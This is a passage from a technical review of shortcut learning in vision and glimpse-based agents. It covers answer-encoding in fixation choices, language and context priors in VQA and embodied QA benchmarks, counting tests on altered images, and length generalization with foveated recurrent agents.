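**A fixation's location** can encode the answer whatever the patch shows, as with the stars and moons. Suppose a third invented agent, Agent C, first gets a blurred view of the whole photograph and then makes one sharp fixation. Its answering network receives only the sharp patch and its coordinates. The agent can look slightly left or slightly right of the center, and both places usually lie on the animal. It looks left if the blurred view shows grass and right otherwise. The answering network has learned to output "yes" for left and "no" for right.

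Agent C is right on 95% of ordinary images and almost always fixates the animal, but its answer depends only on the background. Its two networks learned together from the same reward, so this arrangement would earn as much reward as any other with the same accuracy. Replacing the patch doesn't change the answer, but moving the fixation from left to right changes "yes" to "no", even if both patches show the same brown hide. A researcher who only imposed a new scanpath would correctly find that the fixation affected the answer, but might wrongly conclude that the agent had used what it saw there. To separate the effect of the patch from the effect of its location, the researcher has to change the patch while keeping its coordinates, and then change the coordinates while keeping the patch.

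Jethani and colleagues found real systems that did something similar. They studied methods for explaining classifications in which one network receives the whole input and selects the important parts, and a second network classifies the input from those parts alone. One method, L2X, selected a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and its second network still identified 96.0% of the digits. One pixel contains almost no information about which digit is in the image. The first network had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel.

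To detect this, Jethani and colleagues built a test called EVAL-X. They trained a separate classifier on images in which a coin toss decided whether each pixel was visible, so the pattern of visible pixels carried no information about the digit. This classifier identified only 11.4% of the digits from the pixels L2X chose, about as many as random guessing would. They also trained a selection method, REAL-X, whose own classifier learned from random selections in the same way and so could not learn a code. From the pixels REAL-X chose, its own classifier identified 93.8% of the digits and the EVAL-X classifier identified 86.7%. When two radiologists ranked four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays, REAL-X came first almost every time, with an average rank of 1.08, compared with 3.57 for L2X.

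The selecting network in these methods sees the whole input, as it does in Saccader. A strict glimpse agent has less information to encode in its fixations, because it chooses each one from earlier glimpses alone. But many agents have a peripheral view and also pass the coordinates to the network that answers. In EVA, the coordinates enter the memory together with the blurred surround. One fixation is enough to signal "yes" or "no", and with 361 possible locations it could signal any of 361 answers.

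Withholding the coordinates from the classifier, as Saccader does, removes this code but leaves a subtler one. An agent could choose "cow" because of the grass and then look for the patch that most resembles a cow. The answering network would use that patch, but the background would have determined which patch it got.

Evidence from text classification suggests that EVAL-X can miss this kind of selection. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) took a model's predicted label and selected words from the text that were typical of that label, without examining how the model had reached its prediction. With 10 to 100 words selected, EVAL-X did not flag these made-up explanations, because the words really did indicate the label and the separate classifier predicted it from them too.

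Conflict images can still expose such an agent, because the test doesn't require knowing how the background influenced the answer. If Agent C is shown a cow on a beach, it looks to the right, sees the cow clearly, and answers "no".

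## Which correlations in the data can replace the intended evidence?

An agent can only learn a shortcut if something other than the intended evidence predicts the answers in its training data. In visual question answering, the wording of the question often does. Another object or the background can too, like the grass in the invented cow example. The type of object can also predict the answer, since nearly all dogs have four legs. Shortcuts based on these correlations leave different traces in a scanpath, and one based on the type of object may leave none.

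### When the question predicts the answer

The VQA dataset of 2015 contains many questions with predictable answers. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot et al., 2016) reports that "tennis" is correct for 41% of the questions that begin with "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that begin with "How many". A program that answers "yes" to every question that begins with "Do you see a" scores 87% on them without using the image or the rest of the question. "Yes" is so often correct partly because people wrote the questions while looking at the photographs, and they seldom asked about an object, such as a clock tower, that wasn't there.

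In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) tested three models of the time, two with soft attention and one without. They gave each model the whole image but only the beginning of the question, then lengthened the question step by step. After half the words, the model without attention already gave the same answer as it did to the full question in 40% of cases, and the attention models did so in 49% and 45%. At that point, the models were 67% to 74% as accurate as they were with the full question.

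The models still had the image in that test, so they may have used it. A further test checked this with 263 questions, each asked about at least 25 images in the dataset. For 56% of these questions, the model without attention gave the same answer for at least half of the images. The two attention models did so for 42% and 40% of the questions. Some repeated answers were correct. For example, people asked "What covers the ground?" only about pictures with snow on the ground, so "snow" was always right.

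Goyal and colleagues tried to weaken these priors by pairing images. They showed workers a question, its answer and 24 photographs similar to the original, and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million combinations of image and question. A program that receives only the question must give the same answer for both images in a pair, so it gets at least one wrong.

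After training on the original data, MCB, which won the 2016 VQA competition, scored 60.36% on the original test data and 54.22% on the balanced test data. A program given only the question fell from 48.21% to 41.40%. It still scored 43.01% after training on the balanced data, so the wording continued to predict many answers. For 22% of the original questions, workers found no suitable second image. Sometimes none of the 24 photographs contained the object. In other cases the alternative was too rare, such as a banana that wasn't yellow, so the pairing failed for some of the questions with the strongest priors.

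In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2018), Agrawal, Batra and colleagues made the answer frequencies differ between training and testing. They grouped questions with the same opening words and the same answer, then assigned each whole group to either the training set or the test set. For example, all the "What color is the" questions answered "white" might go into training, and all those answered "black" into testing. The kinds of photographs stayed the same. They called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors".

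| Model | Trained and tested on VQA v2 | Trained and tested on VQA-CP v2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most common training answer for the question type | 32.06% | 8.76% |
| Question only | 43.01% | 15.95% |
| Question and whole image, no attention | 51.61% | 19.73% |
| Stacked attention network | 52.02% | 24.96% |
| MCB | 59.71% | 36.33% |

The stacked attention network lost more than half its accuracy, and the model without attention did hardly better than the question-only program. But VQA-CP is a severe test. If no training question that begins with "What color is the" has the answer "black", a model learns that this combination never occurs, so it might recognize a black dog and still not answer "black". The drop shows that these models relied on the answer frequencies in training, but it does not show that they were unable to use the image.

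None of these models chose fixations. If a glimpse agent answered using only the wording of each question, its fixations would not affect its reward, so REINFORCE would not push its fixation policy consistently in any direction. Its scanpaths might wander, or look much the same on every image. If it could choose when to stop, it might stop early.

An agent usually uses one fixation policy for all questions. If it has to find scarves and dogs to answer some of them, it will probably fixate the bananas even when it answers "yellow" from the wording alone. A language prior is easier to recognize when a strict glimpse agent answers correctly without fixating the bananas.

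### Agents that have to move to see

Answering without looking seems harder when the agent has to travel to the evidence. In *embodied question answering*, researchers place an agent in a simulated house and ask it a question such as "What color is the car?" The agent sees only what is in front of it and has to move and turn until it finds the car. Its route and the views along it form a record similar to a scanpath.

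*Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) compares such agents with programs that never see the house. One program finds the same question in the training data, or the one that shares the most words with it, and gives that question's most frequent answer. The table compares its accuracy with that of two navigating agents, which started at different distances from the target.

| System | 10 steps away | 30 steps away | 50 steps away |
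| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most frequent answer to the nearest training question | 48.45% | 48.45% | 48.45% |
| PACMAN | 50.21% | 42.26% | 40.76% |
| Neural Modular Control | 53.58% | 46.21% | 44.32% |

The program that received only the question, without images, beat both agents unless they started close to the target. All but 6 of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training data, and most questions had one answer that was far more common than the rest. A second question-only program, which averaged numerical representations of the words, correctly answered 53.31% of questions about color and 51.72% of questions about which room an object was in. It correctly answered only 9.09% of questions about what was on, above, below or next to an object. These questions were rare in training and had more varied answers.

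In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) gave an answering model the last images along an ideal route, so that it did not have to navigate. The model scored 64.0% with the question and images, 48.8% with the question alone, and 44.2% with the images alone, even though in that last case it had no way of knowing what the question was. Priors this strong are avoidable. On IQUAD V1, a benchmark with scenes randomized to make answers less predictable, a question-only model scored 41.7%, the same as guessing, while the full model scored 88.3%.

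Wu, Jiang and Yang (2019), in *Revisiting EmbodiedQA*, concluded that accuracy alone is not enough and proposed reporting how much closer an agent gets to the target as well. This measure can detect a blind program that answers well, because such a program navigates no better than chance. But getting close to the target doesn't show that the agent was looking for it. Thomason and colleagues also trained a navigating agent that received images but no question. Starting 30 steps away, it ended up 4.11 meters from the target on average, compared with 4.17 meters for the agent that also received the question. The agents had probably learned where routes in these houses tend to lead.

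Modern vision-language models can also answer without reaching the evidence. In *Answering Without Arriving*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) built 200 test routes through simulated houses, ranging from one room to four or more. They wrote 800 multiple-choice questions about what a robot would see along the way, such as whether it would see a sink before a houseplant. They gave the same model, Qwen3-VL-4B, different amounts of information.

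| What the model received | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Answer options only | 39.0% |
| Question, options and the name of the target's room, but no images | 45.4% |
| Question, options and images it gathered by navigating | 45.5% |
| Question, options and images from the reference route | 57.4% |

Random guessing would score 33.0%. The navigating agent did not reach its target in any of the 200 episodes. It traveled about one meter on average, and the test software ended 172 episodes because the agent was stuck. The software counted an agent as stuck after eight consecutive steps without changing position, even if it was turning to look around, so the test may have cut some searches short. The agent also chose each move from its current view, without any record of earlier ones.

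The scores for individual types of question show that the agent's images made a difference, even though the 45.4% and 45.5% are almost the same.

| Question type | No images | Navigating agent | Reference route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which room an object was in | 65.0% | 46.3% | 65.4% |
| Whether an object was present | 57.5% | 40.7% | 71.4% |
| Which object came into view first | 43.8% | 57.5% | 73.2% |
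| Whether an object later went out of view | 36.3% | 61.8% | 39.6% |
| How many rooms the robot entered | 28.4% | 32.8% | 68.1% |

The navigating agent did much worse than the blind control on some types of question and much better on others, and the differences cancelled out. Only the blind control received the name of the target's room, so the two conditions differed in more than images. A better score also doesn't always mean that the agent saw more, since the model scored 60.3% from the answer options alone on questions about which object came first.

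The 57.4% for the reference route does not come entirely from visual evidence either. For 69 of the 116 questions about the number of rooms, the correct answer was the same as the number of images supplied. Counting the images would therefore score 59.5%, not far below the model's 68.1%. For questions about whether an object later went out of view, the researchers' software often left out the image in which the object was missing, which helps explain the low score on those questions. The software also picked the images for each question, so the 11.9-point advantage over the navigating agent reflects both a better route and this selection.

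The agent traveled about a meter, so it could not have seen most of a tour through four rooms. Any correct answers about the later rooms must have come from priors or luck, which its accuracy alone would not show.

### When another object predicts the answer

Some shortcuts require looking at the image, but at the wrong thing. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched for these shortcuts in VQA v2. They reduced each training example to a list of the words in the question, the objects a detector found in the image, and the answer. An algorithm then turned combinations that occurred about eight or more times into rules, and the researchers kept the rules that were right at least 30% of the time.

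The search produced about 1.12 million overlapping rules, and roughly 90% of them combined words with objects. One rule predicts "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It was right for 98.05% of the 667 training examples it applied to, and for 98.97% of 291 examples in a separate validation set. It fails on the question "What sport field is in the background?" when someone is holding a racket in front of a soccer field.

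The researchers then divided the validation set. In 63,298 examples, which they named VQA-CE for "counterexamples", every rule that applied gave a wrong answer. In another 147,681 examples, which they called easy, at least one rule gave the right answer.

| Model | All examples | Easy examples | Counterexamples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rules themselves | 42.26% | 61.13% | 0.00% |
| Question only | 44.12% | 58.61% | 11.59% |
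| Stacked attention network | 55.61% | 68.45% | 26.64% |
| UpDown | 63.52% | 76.69% | 33.91% |
| ViLBERT | 67.77% | 80.50% | 39.24% |

All the models did far worse on the counterexamples. That alone doesn't prove they used the rules, because questions with unusual answers may be harder for other reasons. For more direct evidence, Dancette and colleagues looked for individual rules that a model appeared to follow even when they gave the wrong answer. One rule gave "skateboarding" when the question contained "sport", "this" and "what" and the image showed a skateboard. It applied to 31 validation examples and was wrong for four. UpDown and ViLBERT both answered "skateboarding" for all 31. The question-only model never did, so the image must have influenced the answer. Still, the researchers selected the most striking cases from a huge number of rules, and this one had only four counterexamples.

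They also tested seven methods for reducing bias in UpDown. Most had improved its accuracy on VQA-CP by roughly 5 to 20 points, but on the counterexamples they changed it by between −1.66 and +0.50 points. Methods that worked against one correlation therefore did not work against another. Several of the methods had also benefited from advance information about how the answer frequencies in VQA-CP would change.

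In *SwapMix*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2022) altered objects that were irrelevant to the question. They used GQA, a dataset that lists the objects needed for each step of a question, and treated all other objects as irrelevant. The models they tested receive each object in an image as a list of numbers. They replaced the list for one irrelevant object with that of a similar object from another image, such as a car in place of a bus, or a yellow bus in place of a red one. They tried up to 20 replacements for each irrelevant object, one at a time. In one image, replacing a tennis ball with a soccer ball changed a model's answer about the color of a woman's dress from "orange" to "white".

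For MCAN, an attention-based model, at least one replacement changed 45.05% of the answers that had been correct. This figure partly reflects the number of attempts. Suppose an image has ten irrelevant objects, which makes 200 replacements, and each has an independent 0.3% chance of changing the answer. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.997²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45

So a very small sensitivity to each replacement could produce a similar result. But with half as many replacements, the same calculation gives 26%, while Gupta and colleagues found 38.1%. This suggests that the changes were spread unevenly, with some answers depending much more on context than others.

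The researchers also retrained MCAN with human labels for every object and its properties instead of an object detector's output. Its accuracy rose from 70.55% to 90.34%, and the share of correct answers that a replacement could change fell to 16.40%. They concluded that reliance on context comes largely from poor perception. If a model can't make out the color of a dress, the objects around it may help it guess. In a second model, LXMERT, that share rose instead, from 10.10% to 18.85%. But the LXMERT version that used the detector had already seen the test images in earlier training, so the comparison is unreliable.

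A scanpath is most useful for detecting this kind of shortcut. If an agent has to name the sport played on the field in the background, but fixates on a racket and stops, it has skipped the intended evidence. If it does this on many images, and answers "tennis" even when the field is for soccer, it has probably learned a shortcut.

A fixation on the racket doesn't by itself show that the agent used a shortcut, because a racket is good evidence of which game the person holding it is playing. Fixations can also fail to reveal a shortcut if the agent has a blurred peripheral view. It may detect the racket there, fixate the field as it should, and still answer "tennis" because of the racket.

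### When the typical object predicts the answer

An agent can also take a shortcut by recognizing the right object and answering with what is usually true of such objects. To expose this, researchers alter a familiar object and ask about the part they changed. Vo and colleagues ran seven sets of these tests, adding extra legs to animals and changing logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. All five vision-language models answered every question about the original subjects correctly. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers were the ones that would normally be right.

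The wording of the questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", did not suggest a wrong answer. Asking directly, for example whether a five-legged animal had four legs, didn't help much either, and the models were right 25.11% of the time. After the researchers removed the background, average accuracy on the counting questions rose to 38.14% and the share of typical answers fell to 35.12%. The background had apparently made the models more likely to give the typical answer, even though it contained none of the parts to count.

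A pattern within a single image can have a similar effect. Vo and colleagues invented grids in which the number of shapes in each cell increased toward the center, except in one cell that broke the pattern. The models gave the correct number for that cell only 22.44% of the time, and more than half of their errors matched the number that fit the pattern. Because the grids were new, the models could not have memorized the answers.

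These models date from 2025, and newer ones still make such errors, though less often. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) created 554 pairs of pictures that differed only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. They kept most of the numbers small so that failures would not just reflect difficulty with counting. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. The majority answers of people who saw each picture for a few seconds were correct for 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones.

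Of the models' errors, 77% were the typical number. Each question had four options, so the share would have been about a third if errors fell evenly on the three wrong ones. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones, below two smaller open models. A high score on normal pictures is therefore weak evidence that a model counts.

The models must have identified the animal from the picture, because accuracy hardly changed when Alzahrani and colleagues replaced words like "parrot" in the question with "animal". This shortcut is therefore more than a language prior, though it can look like one when the question names a familiar animal. Keeping the counted parts sharp and blurring everything else raised accuracy on the altered pictures by only 4.3 points. The researchers point out that a leg or a feather is often enough to identify the animal.

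*Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) also retested 14 models on some of Vo and colleagues' counting questions, but flipped the pictures and asked the models to count each visible leg as one "ITEM". Together, these changes raised accuracy and reduced typical answers for all 14 models. The legs to count were the same, so the improvement must have come from making the task less familiar.

An agent that answers with the typical number instead of counting can still have a perfect scanpath. Suppose a glimpse agent has to count a dog's legs, and it fixates the head, moves along the body and looks at each paw in turn. On a normal dog the agent answers "four", and nobody can tell from its fixations whether it counted the legs or just recognized a dog. It might fixate all five paws of a five-legged dog and still answer "four". A single error like this could be a miscount, so researchers need many altered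 pictures to see whether the wrong answers cluster on the typical number.

Some scanpaths would still be informative. If a strict glimpse agent fixates only the dog's head and answers "four", it cannot have counted the legs. Scanpaths are harder to interpret when a part is missing, because the agent can't fixate a leg that isn't there. Alzahrani and colleagues' models gave the typical number for 64% to 67% of the pictures with parts removed and 22% to 36% of those with parts added.

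On altered pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the counted parts 35.2% more attention when it answered correctly than when it answered incorrectly, and Gemma-3-4B gave them 19.6% more. These figures are averages of soft-attention weights, not fixations. They also don't show that attention improves counting, because a part that is easier to see might both attract more attention and be easier to count. The researchers therefore increased the attention to those parts directly. Across 14 models, accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, even with the best of 12 settings for each model. Too little attention to the right place can explain only a small part of the problem. This result also matters for methods that supervise attention during training.

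### When relying on a prior becomes an error

Using a prior isn't always a mistake. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh wrote in 2016 that the behavior they found was "in some sense" correct, because the models' training was meant to capture the dataset's statistics. Context also helps with ordinary images. When Gupta and colleagues trained MCAN on pictures with randomly replaced context, replacing the context could change 26.94% of its correct answers, down from 45.05%, but its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 70.55% to 61.04%.

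Bayes' rule shows how much an agent should rely on a prior. Suppose only one dog picture in 10,000 shows a fifth leg. An agent gets a blurred glimpse that is 50 times as likely if the dog has five legs as if it has four. The odds are still about 200 to 1 in favor of four, so the agent should answer "four". If it then gets a sharp view that is a million times as likely with five legs as with four, the odds become about 5,000 to 1 in favor of five, and answering "four" would be an error even though the prior is the same.

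This also offers a possible defense of the models that Vo and colleagues tested. A classifier that used one model's vision component to distinguish four-legged from five-legged animals was right 95.26% of the time, so its answer was about 20 times as likely to be right as wrong. A prior of 10,000 to 1 should outweigh evidence of that strength. People who see the picture clearly have much stronger evidence, so their accuracy doesn't show that a model with poorer vision weighed its evidence badly.

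The defense is weaker for a model that knows the pictures may be unusual. Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some images had been digitally altered and told them to count only what they saw. After such a warning, a fifth leg is no longer a one-in-10,000 event, and even moderately strong evidence should outweigh the prior. Yet average accuracy on the altered pictures rose only from 49.5% to 53.8%. Letting four of the models reason before answering, without the warning, raised their accuracy by 3.8 points. Weak perception may still explain some of the failures, but the models adjusted their answers far less than the warning justified.

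A prior can also come from the wrong population of askers. In the original VQA dataset, "yes" was a good answer to "Is there a clock" because people asked about clocks they could see. The same prior would mislead an agent answering someone who can't see the picture, who may ask because they don't know. People also ask about things because they suspect something unusual. If a farmer asks how many legs a newborn calf has, the calf probably isn't typical, which makes the usual answer of four less reliable.

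An agent that can choose where to look can gather more evidence when what it has is weak. If a blurred glimpse leaves the number of legs uncertain, it can fixate the legs before answering. Whether another look is worthwhile depends on how much effort it takes and how likely it is to change the answer. Stopping early is reasonable when the prior favors one answer by 10,000 to 1 and nothing looks odd, but not when the question is which of two objects a robot saw first and the agent has seen neither.

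## Does a wider view encourage shortcuts?

An agent can use all the right evidence and still learn a rule that works only for problems of the size it saw in training. Madan and colleagues argue that a model is more likely to learn such a rule if it receives the whole image at once, and that a narrow, moving view helps prevent this. They tested the claim by measuring *length generalization*, the ability to solve problems that take more steps than any in the training data.

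### Two tasks with switches

In the first task, an image shows switches in random places, each marked 1 (pressed) or 0 (not pressed). The model has to determine whether the number of pressed switches is odd or even, which is called its *parity*. If four switches are marked 1, 0, 1 and 1, three are pressed, so the answer is "odd". A person could also find the answer without counting, by starting from "even" and changing the answer at each pressed switch. After each of the four switches, the answer would be odd, odd, even and odd.

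If each switch has a 50% chance of being pressed, someone who has read three of the four still has only a 50% chance of being right, because the last switch decides the answer. No single part of the image predicts the answer the way grass predicts a cow.

The order of the switches matters in the second task, which Madan and colleagues call a state machine. The model starts with a number (0, 1 or 2) and follows arrows from switch to switch. A switch marked 0 adds 1 to the number. A switch marked 1 leaves the number alone but reverses the rule, so later 0s subtract 1 until another 1 reverses it again. The numbers wrap around, so 2 plus 1 is 0, and 0 minus 1 is 2. Starting from 0, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 0 gives 1, 1, 0, 2. The same four switches in the order 0, 0, 1, 0 give 1, 2, 2, 1, so counting the switches of each kind is not enough.

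### Why a full view allows a rule tied to length

A model that sees the whole image can count the pressed switches in parallel and then look up whether the total is odd. If the training images have 2 to 10 switches, a table with entries for totals from 0 to 10 gives the right answer on all of them, so the model never has to learn an entry for 13.

A model that keeps a running answer needs only four rules:

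| Running answer | Next switch | New answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Even | 0 | Even |
| Even | 1 | Odd |
| Odd | 0 | Odd |
| Odd | 1 | Even |

All four are common in training, and the twentieth switch requires the same rules as the second.

Liu, Ash and colleagues found signs of the counting rule in models that process sequences of symbols (*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, 2022). Their Transformers tracked parity almost perfectly when 1s and 0s were equally common, as in training. Accuracy fell when the researchers changed the share of 1s, and it was lower for totals that had been rare in training. An LSTM, a recurrent network that processes one symbol at a time, made no errors in these tests. Liu and colleagues note that counting in parallel is a valid way to compute parity. It is a shortcut in the sense used here only when the model has learned an incomplete table.

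Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, tested whether a network reuses what it learns at one length when it solves another. They measured this with a *sharing factor*:

κ = (*N*₂ + *N*₃ + … + *N*_L) / *N*_joint

*N*₂ is the number of training examples a network needs to learn sequences of length 2 alone, *N*₃ the number for length 3, and so on up to the longest length, *L*. *N*_joint is the number a single network needs to learn all lengths together. If nine separate networks need 100 examples each and one joint network needs 300, κ is 900/300 = 3, so examples of one length help the network learn the others.

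The networks had to add numbers modulo 5, where the sum returns to 0 after 4. For lengths 2 to 10, a Transformer that wrote out its partial sums had a sharing factor of 0.28, meaning that learning all the lengths together took about 3.6 times as many examples as learning each one separately. Two recurrent networks had factors well above 1 when they learned from final answers alone or from a partial sum for each input symbol. The networks with high sharing factors were also the ones that could solve longer sequences than they had trained on.

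### A narrow view and a memory

Madan and colleagues named their agent FoveAgent-LSTM. Its sharp glimpse and its peripheral view are both 80 pixels across, but the peripheral view covers an area four times as wide, about a tenth of a 1,200-by-800-pixel training image. The agent's memory is an LSTM. It computes its movements and its answer from this memory, as the Recurrent Attention Model does, but it also decides when to stop.

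For each switch task, the researchers trained the agent on 50,000 example scanpaths over images with 2 to 10 switches. In testing, they counted an answer as wrong if the agent missed a switch, even when the answer was right. The agent remained highly accurate when tested with up to 20 switches and on images of other sizes.

They also trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model, on the full images together with written descriptions of the same fixation positions. It was accurate with up to 10 switches but much less accurate beyond that. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers prompted without training them on the task, also did worse as the images became more complex. They often missed switches or misread arrows. In other cases they seemed to have the right information but made mistakes tracking the state.

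FoveAgent-LSTM and Qwen differ in many ways besides their view. For a closer comparison, the researchers kept the same recurrent network and changed only its visual input. The table shows the results on the parity task.

| What the network received at each step | Accuracy within the training range | Accuracy with more switches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The full sharp image | High | Fell |
| The full sharp image and sharp glimpses | High | Fell |
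| Sharp glimpses and a low-resolution peripheral view | High | Stayed high |

The second version is the most informative. It received sharp glimpses like those FoveAgent-LSTM used to solve longer tasks, so it had the evidence needed to update a running answer. But with the full image also available, it learned a method that failed on longer tasks. An observer might not notice this from its scanpath, which could be as orderly as FoveAgent-LSTM's.

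Madan and colleagues inferred a shortcut from these failures but did not identify the rule the networks had learned. If a network counted the pressed switches but had learned the answers only for totals up to 10, its accuracy would decline gradually as switches were added. With half of the switches pressed on average, the total exceeds 10 in only 0.3% of images with 12 switches and in 41% of images with 20. If the network guessed on those images, it would still be right about 79% of the time with 20 switches. A network with a separate rule for each number of switches would start failing at 11 switches.

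The researchers also varied the peripheral view, from as wide as the sharp glimpse to 16 times as wide, which is wider than the training images. They scored each version by dividing its accuracy by its average number of steps. The highest-scoring version had a view four times as wide as the glimpse, at a resolution of 80 pixels. Making the view wider or sharper lowered the score. Pan and colleagues also found that a moderate peripheral view worked best, though for making scanpaths human-like and not for accuracy.

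The score combines accuracy and speed. A wider view should let an agent finish in fewer steps, which would raise its score, so the decline suggests that accuracy fell. But we can't tell from the scores how much it fell with each increase in the view, because a less accurate agent can score higher if it is faster. An agent that is right 90% of the time after 30 steps scores 3 points per step, while one that is right 60% of the time after 15 steps scores 4.

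A narrow view also had to be paired with the right kind of memory. In another experiment, the researchers gave several networks the same fixed series of glimpses from the state machine task. Only the nonlinear recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, solved longer sequences. Transformers failed, as did Mamba and xLSTM, which the researchers class as linear recurrent networks. A Transformer can access all its earlier glimpses at once, so it can process them together, much as it would a full image.

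### Tasks on which the full image helps

Madan and colleagues included a search task that requires no running answer. The model has to determine whether an image contains, for example, a red L among red Ts and green Ls. It trained on images with fewer than 10 distracting letters, and the researchers tested it on larger images with more letters. The full-image Qwen model did much better on this task than FoveAgent-LSTM.

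A full-image model can check every location for the right combination of color and shape, a rule that doesn't change with the number of letters, while an agent with a narrow view has to find the letter first. Many questions about photographs, such as what color someone's scarf is, are closer to this task than to parity. Qwen's success here also makes it less likely that larger images or more objects alone caused its failure on the longer switch tasks.

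The researchers then tried a more realistic problem, finding the *roots* of a function, the points where its curve crosses zero. Each image contained several plots, and each question was about a specific plot and curve. The models trained on images with up to six plots and up to six roots per curve. The test images had seven to nine plots, seven to ten roots per curve, or both.

No large pretrained vision-language model with a recurrent memory was available for this task, so the researchers adapted Qwen2.5-VL-3B. One version received only the full image, while the others received an overview plus sharp glimpses 200 pixels wide at the locations they chose. All versions were trained on the same written search steps.

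| Test | Full image only (1,200 × 800) | Overview of 480 × 320 and glimpses | Overview of 600 × 400 and glimpses | Full image (1,200 × 800) and glimpses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same range as training | 57.24% | 74.50% | 80.44% | 82.26% |
| More plots | 50.12% | 57.49% | 68.78% | 77.24% |
| More roots | 32.63% | 61.62% | 65.85% | 67.12% |
| More of both | 35.53% | 50.92% | 59.70% | 57.46% |

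Glimpses helped in every test, and they also helped when the versions with and without them used the same amount of visual computation. But the version with glimpses and the full sharp image did best in three of the four tests, whereas a full image had hurt performance on longer parity tasks. When the number of plots increased, the version with the coarsest overview lost 17 points and the version with the full image lost 5. Access to fine detail therefore explains these results better than protection from shortcuts does.

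The results are also weak evidence of whether a model can keep track of a longer series of roots, because the researchers' formula measures only the share of reported roots that are correct. A model that reported only three of nine roots, all correctly, would score 100%. Madan and colleagues advise caution about the gains with more roots, because ten is not far beyond the training range of six.

### What the agent learned and what it was taught

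On the switch tasks, FoveAgent-LSTM follows the arrows, stops at each switch and answers after the last one. It learned this apparently sound strategy by imitating ideal scanpaths rather than discovering it on its own. The researchers generated these scanpaths with a program that knew where the switches were. They added random shifts to the example fixations so that the agent would also learn to recover from inaccurate movements.

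The agent also received a label at every step for whether its sharp glimpse showed a 0 switch, a 1 switch, or no switch. Its training therefore covered where to look and how to read what was there. The labels did not include the running answer, so the agent had to learn how to combine the switches from the final answer alone.

The agent's orderly fixations mainly show that it learned to imitate the examples. It also generalized somewhat, because it kept following the arrows on tasks with twice as many switches as in training. In a harder version of the parity task, the researchers removed the arrows, and the agent had to search for unvisited switches. It still solved longer tasks, but only after the researchers let it zoom in and out and mark each visited switch with a black dot. The dots served as an external memory and made training much easier. The example scanpaths again came from a program.

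Accuracy is a better guide than the scanpath to whether the agent used what it saw. If each switch is equally likely to be pressed or not, an agent that ignores even one will be right only half the time. An agent that is nearly always right must therefore depend on every switch, although it could read some of them in its peripheral view. This inference rarely works for questions about photographs, because part of the evidence is usually enough for a good guess.

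### Glimpses that follow salience

A narrow view can also help when the test images contain unfamiliar shapes. *Mind the Gap* (Kolner, Ortner and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called Glimpse-based Active Perception, whose fixations follow a fixed rule. The system measures how much each small patch differs from its neighbors and fixates the most distinctive one. It then blocks the area around that point so it isn't selected again, and repeats the process, usually 15 to 35 times. A second network computes the answer from all the glimpses and their locations together.

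In one test, the system had to decide whether two shapes were the same. The researchers trained it on one family of shapes and tested it on 13 sets of new ones. They compared two answering networks, a Transformer and a variant called the Abstractor, which compares the contents of the glimpses but builds its answer from their locations. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Answering network | Whole image, divided into patches | Salient glimpses |
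| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 50.0% | 76.3% |
| Abstractor | 66.2% | 89.6% |

Glimpses also helped with more abstract relations. In one task, the system had to match a pair of identical symbols with another identical pair, or a pair of different symbols with another pair that differed. After training on 5 symbols, the Abstractor was right on 95 new ones 96.3% of the time with glimpses and 51.3% with the whole image.

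To examine what made the glimpses useful, the researchers then trained the Abstractor on 11 tasks that involve judging whether shapes are the same, with 1,000 images per task.

| What the Abstractor received | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The whole image, as 64 patches on a regular grid | 51.3% |
| 15 glimpses, shifted to positions on the grid | 58.6% |
| 15 glimpses, centered on salient points | 93.1% |
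| The contents of the salient glimpses, without their locations | 81.0% |
| The locations of the salient glimpses, without their contents | 66.3% |

Reducing the input from 64 patches to 15 had a much smaller effect than centering the glimpses on the edges and corners of the shapes. The whole-image version scored close to chance even on the kinds of images it had trained on. A shortcut would have worked on those images, so this version had learned neither a shortcut nor the task.

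A network given only locations and no pixels reached 66.3% accuracy, probably because identical shapes produce salient points in the same arrangement, which the network can compare.

The fixations don't show how the system compares the shapes. They follow local contrast, so with the same settings the system would produce the same scanpath for an image whatever the question. The system also doesn't use recurrence, because the answering network receives all the glimpses together. Kolner and colleagues tested it on new shapes but not on longer problems, so its success isn't evidence for or against the claim about length generalization.

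### Are a narrow view and recurrence both necessary?

Madan and colleagues suggest that a local view and recurrence are each necessary for this kind of generalization, and together sufficient. Their comparisons show that both made a difference in the designs they tested, but several models from other groups can solve larger problems while receiving the whole input.

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network that receives the entire problem again in every round of processing. It learned to compute the running parity of 32-bit sequences and then performed well on 512-bit sequences. Another version trained on 9-by-9 mazes and solved many 201-by-201 mazes. Although these networks receive the whole problem, they are convolutional, so each layer combines information only from neighboring positions.

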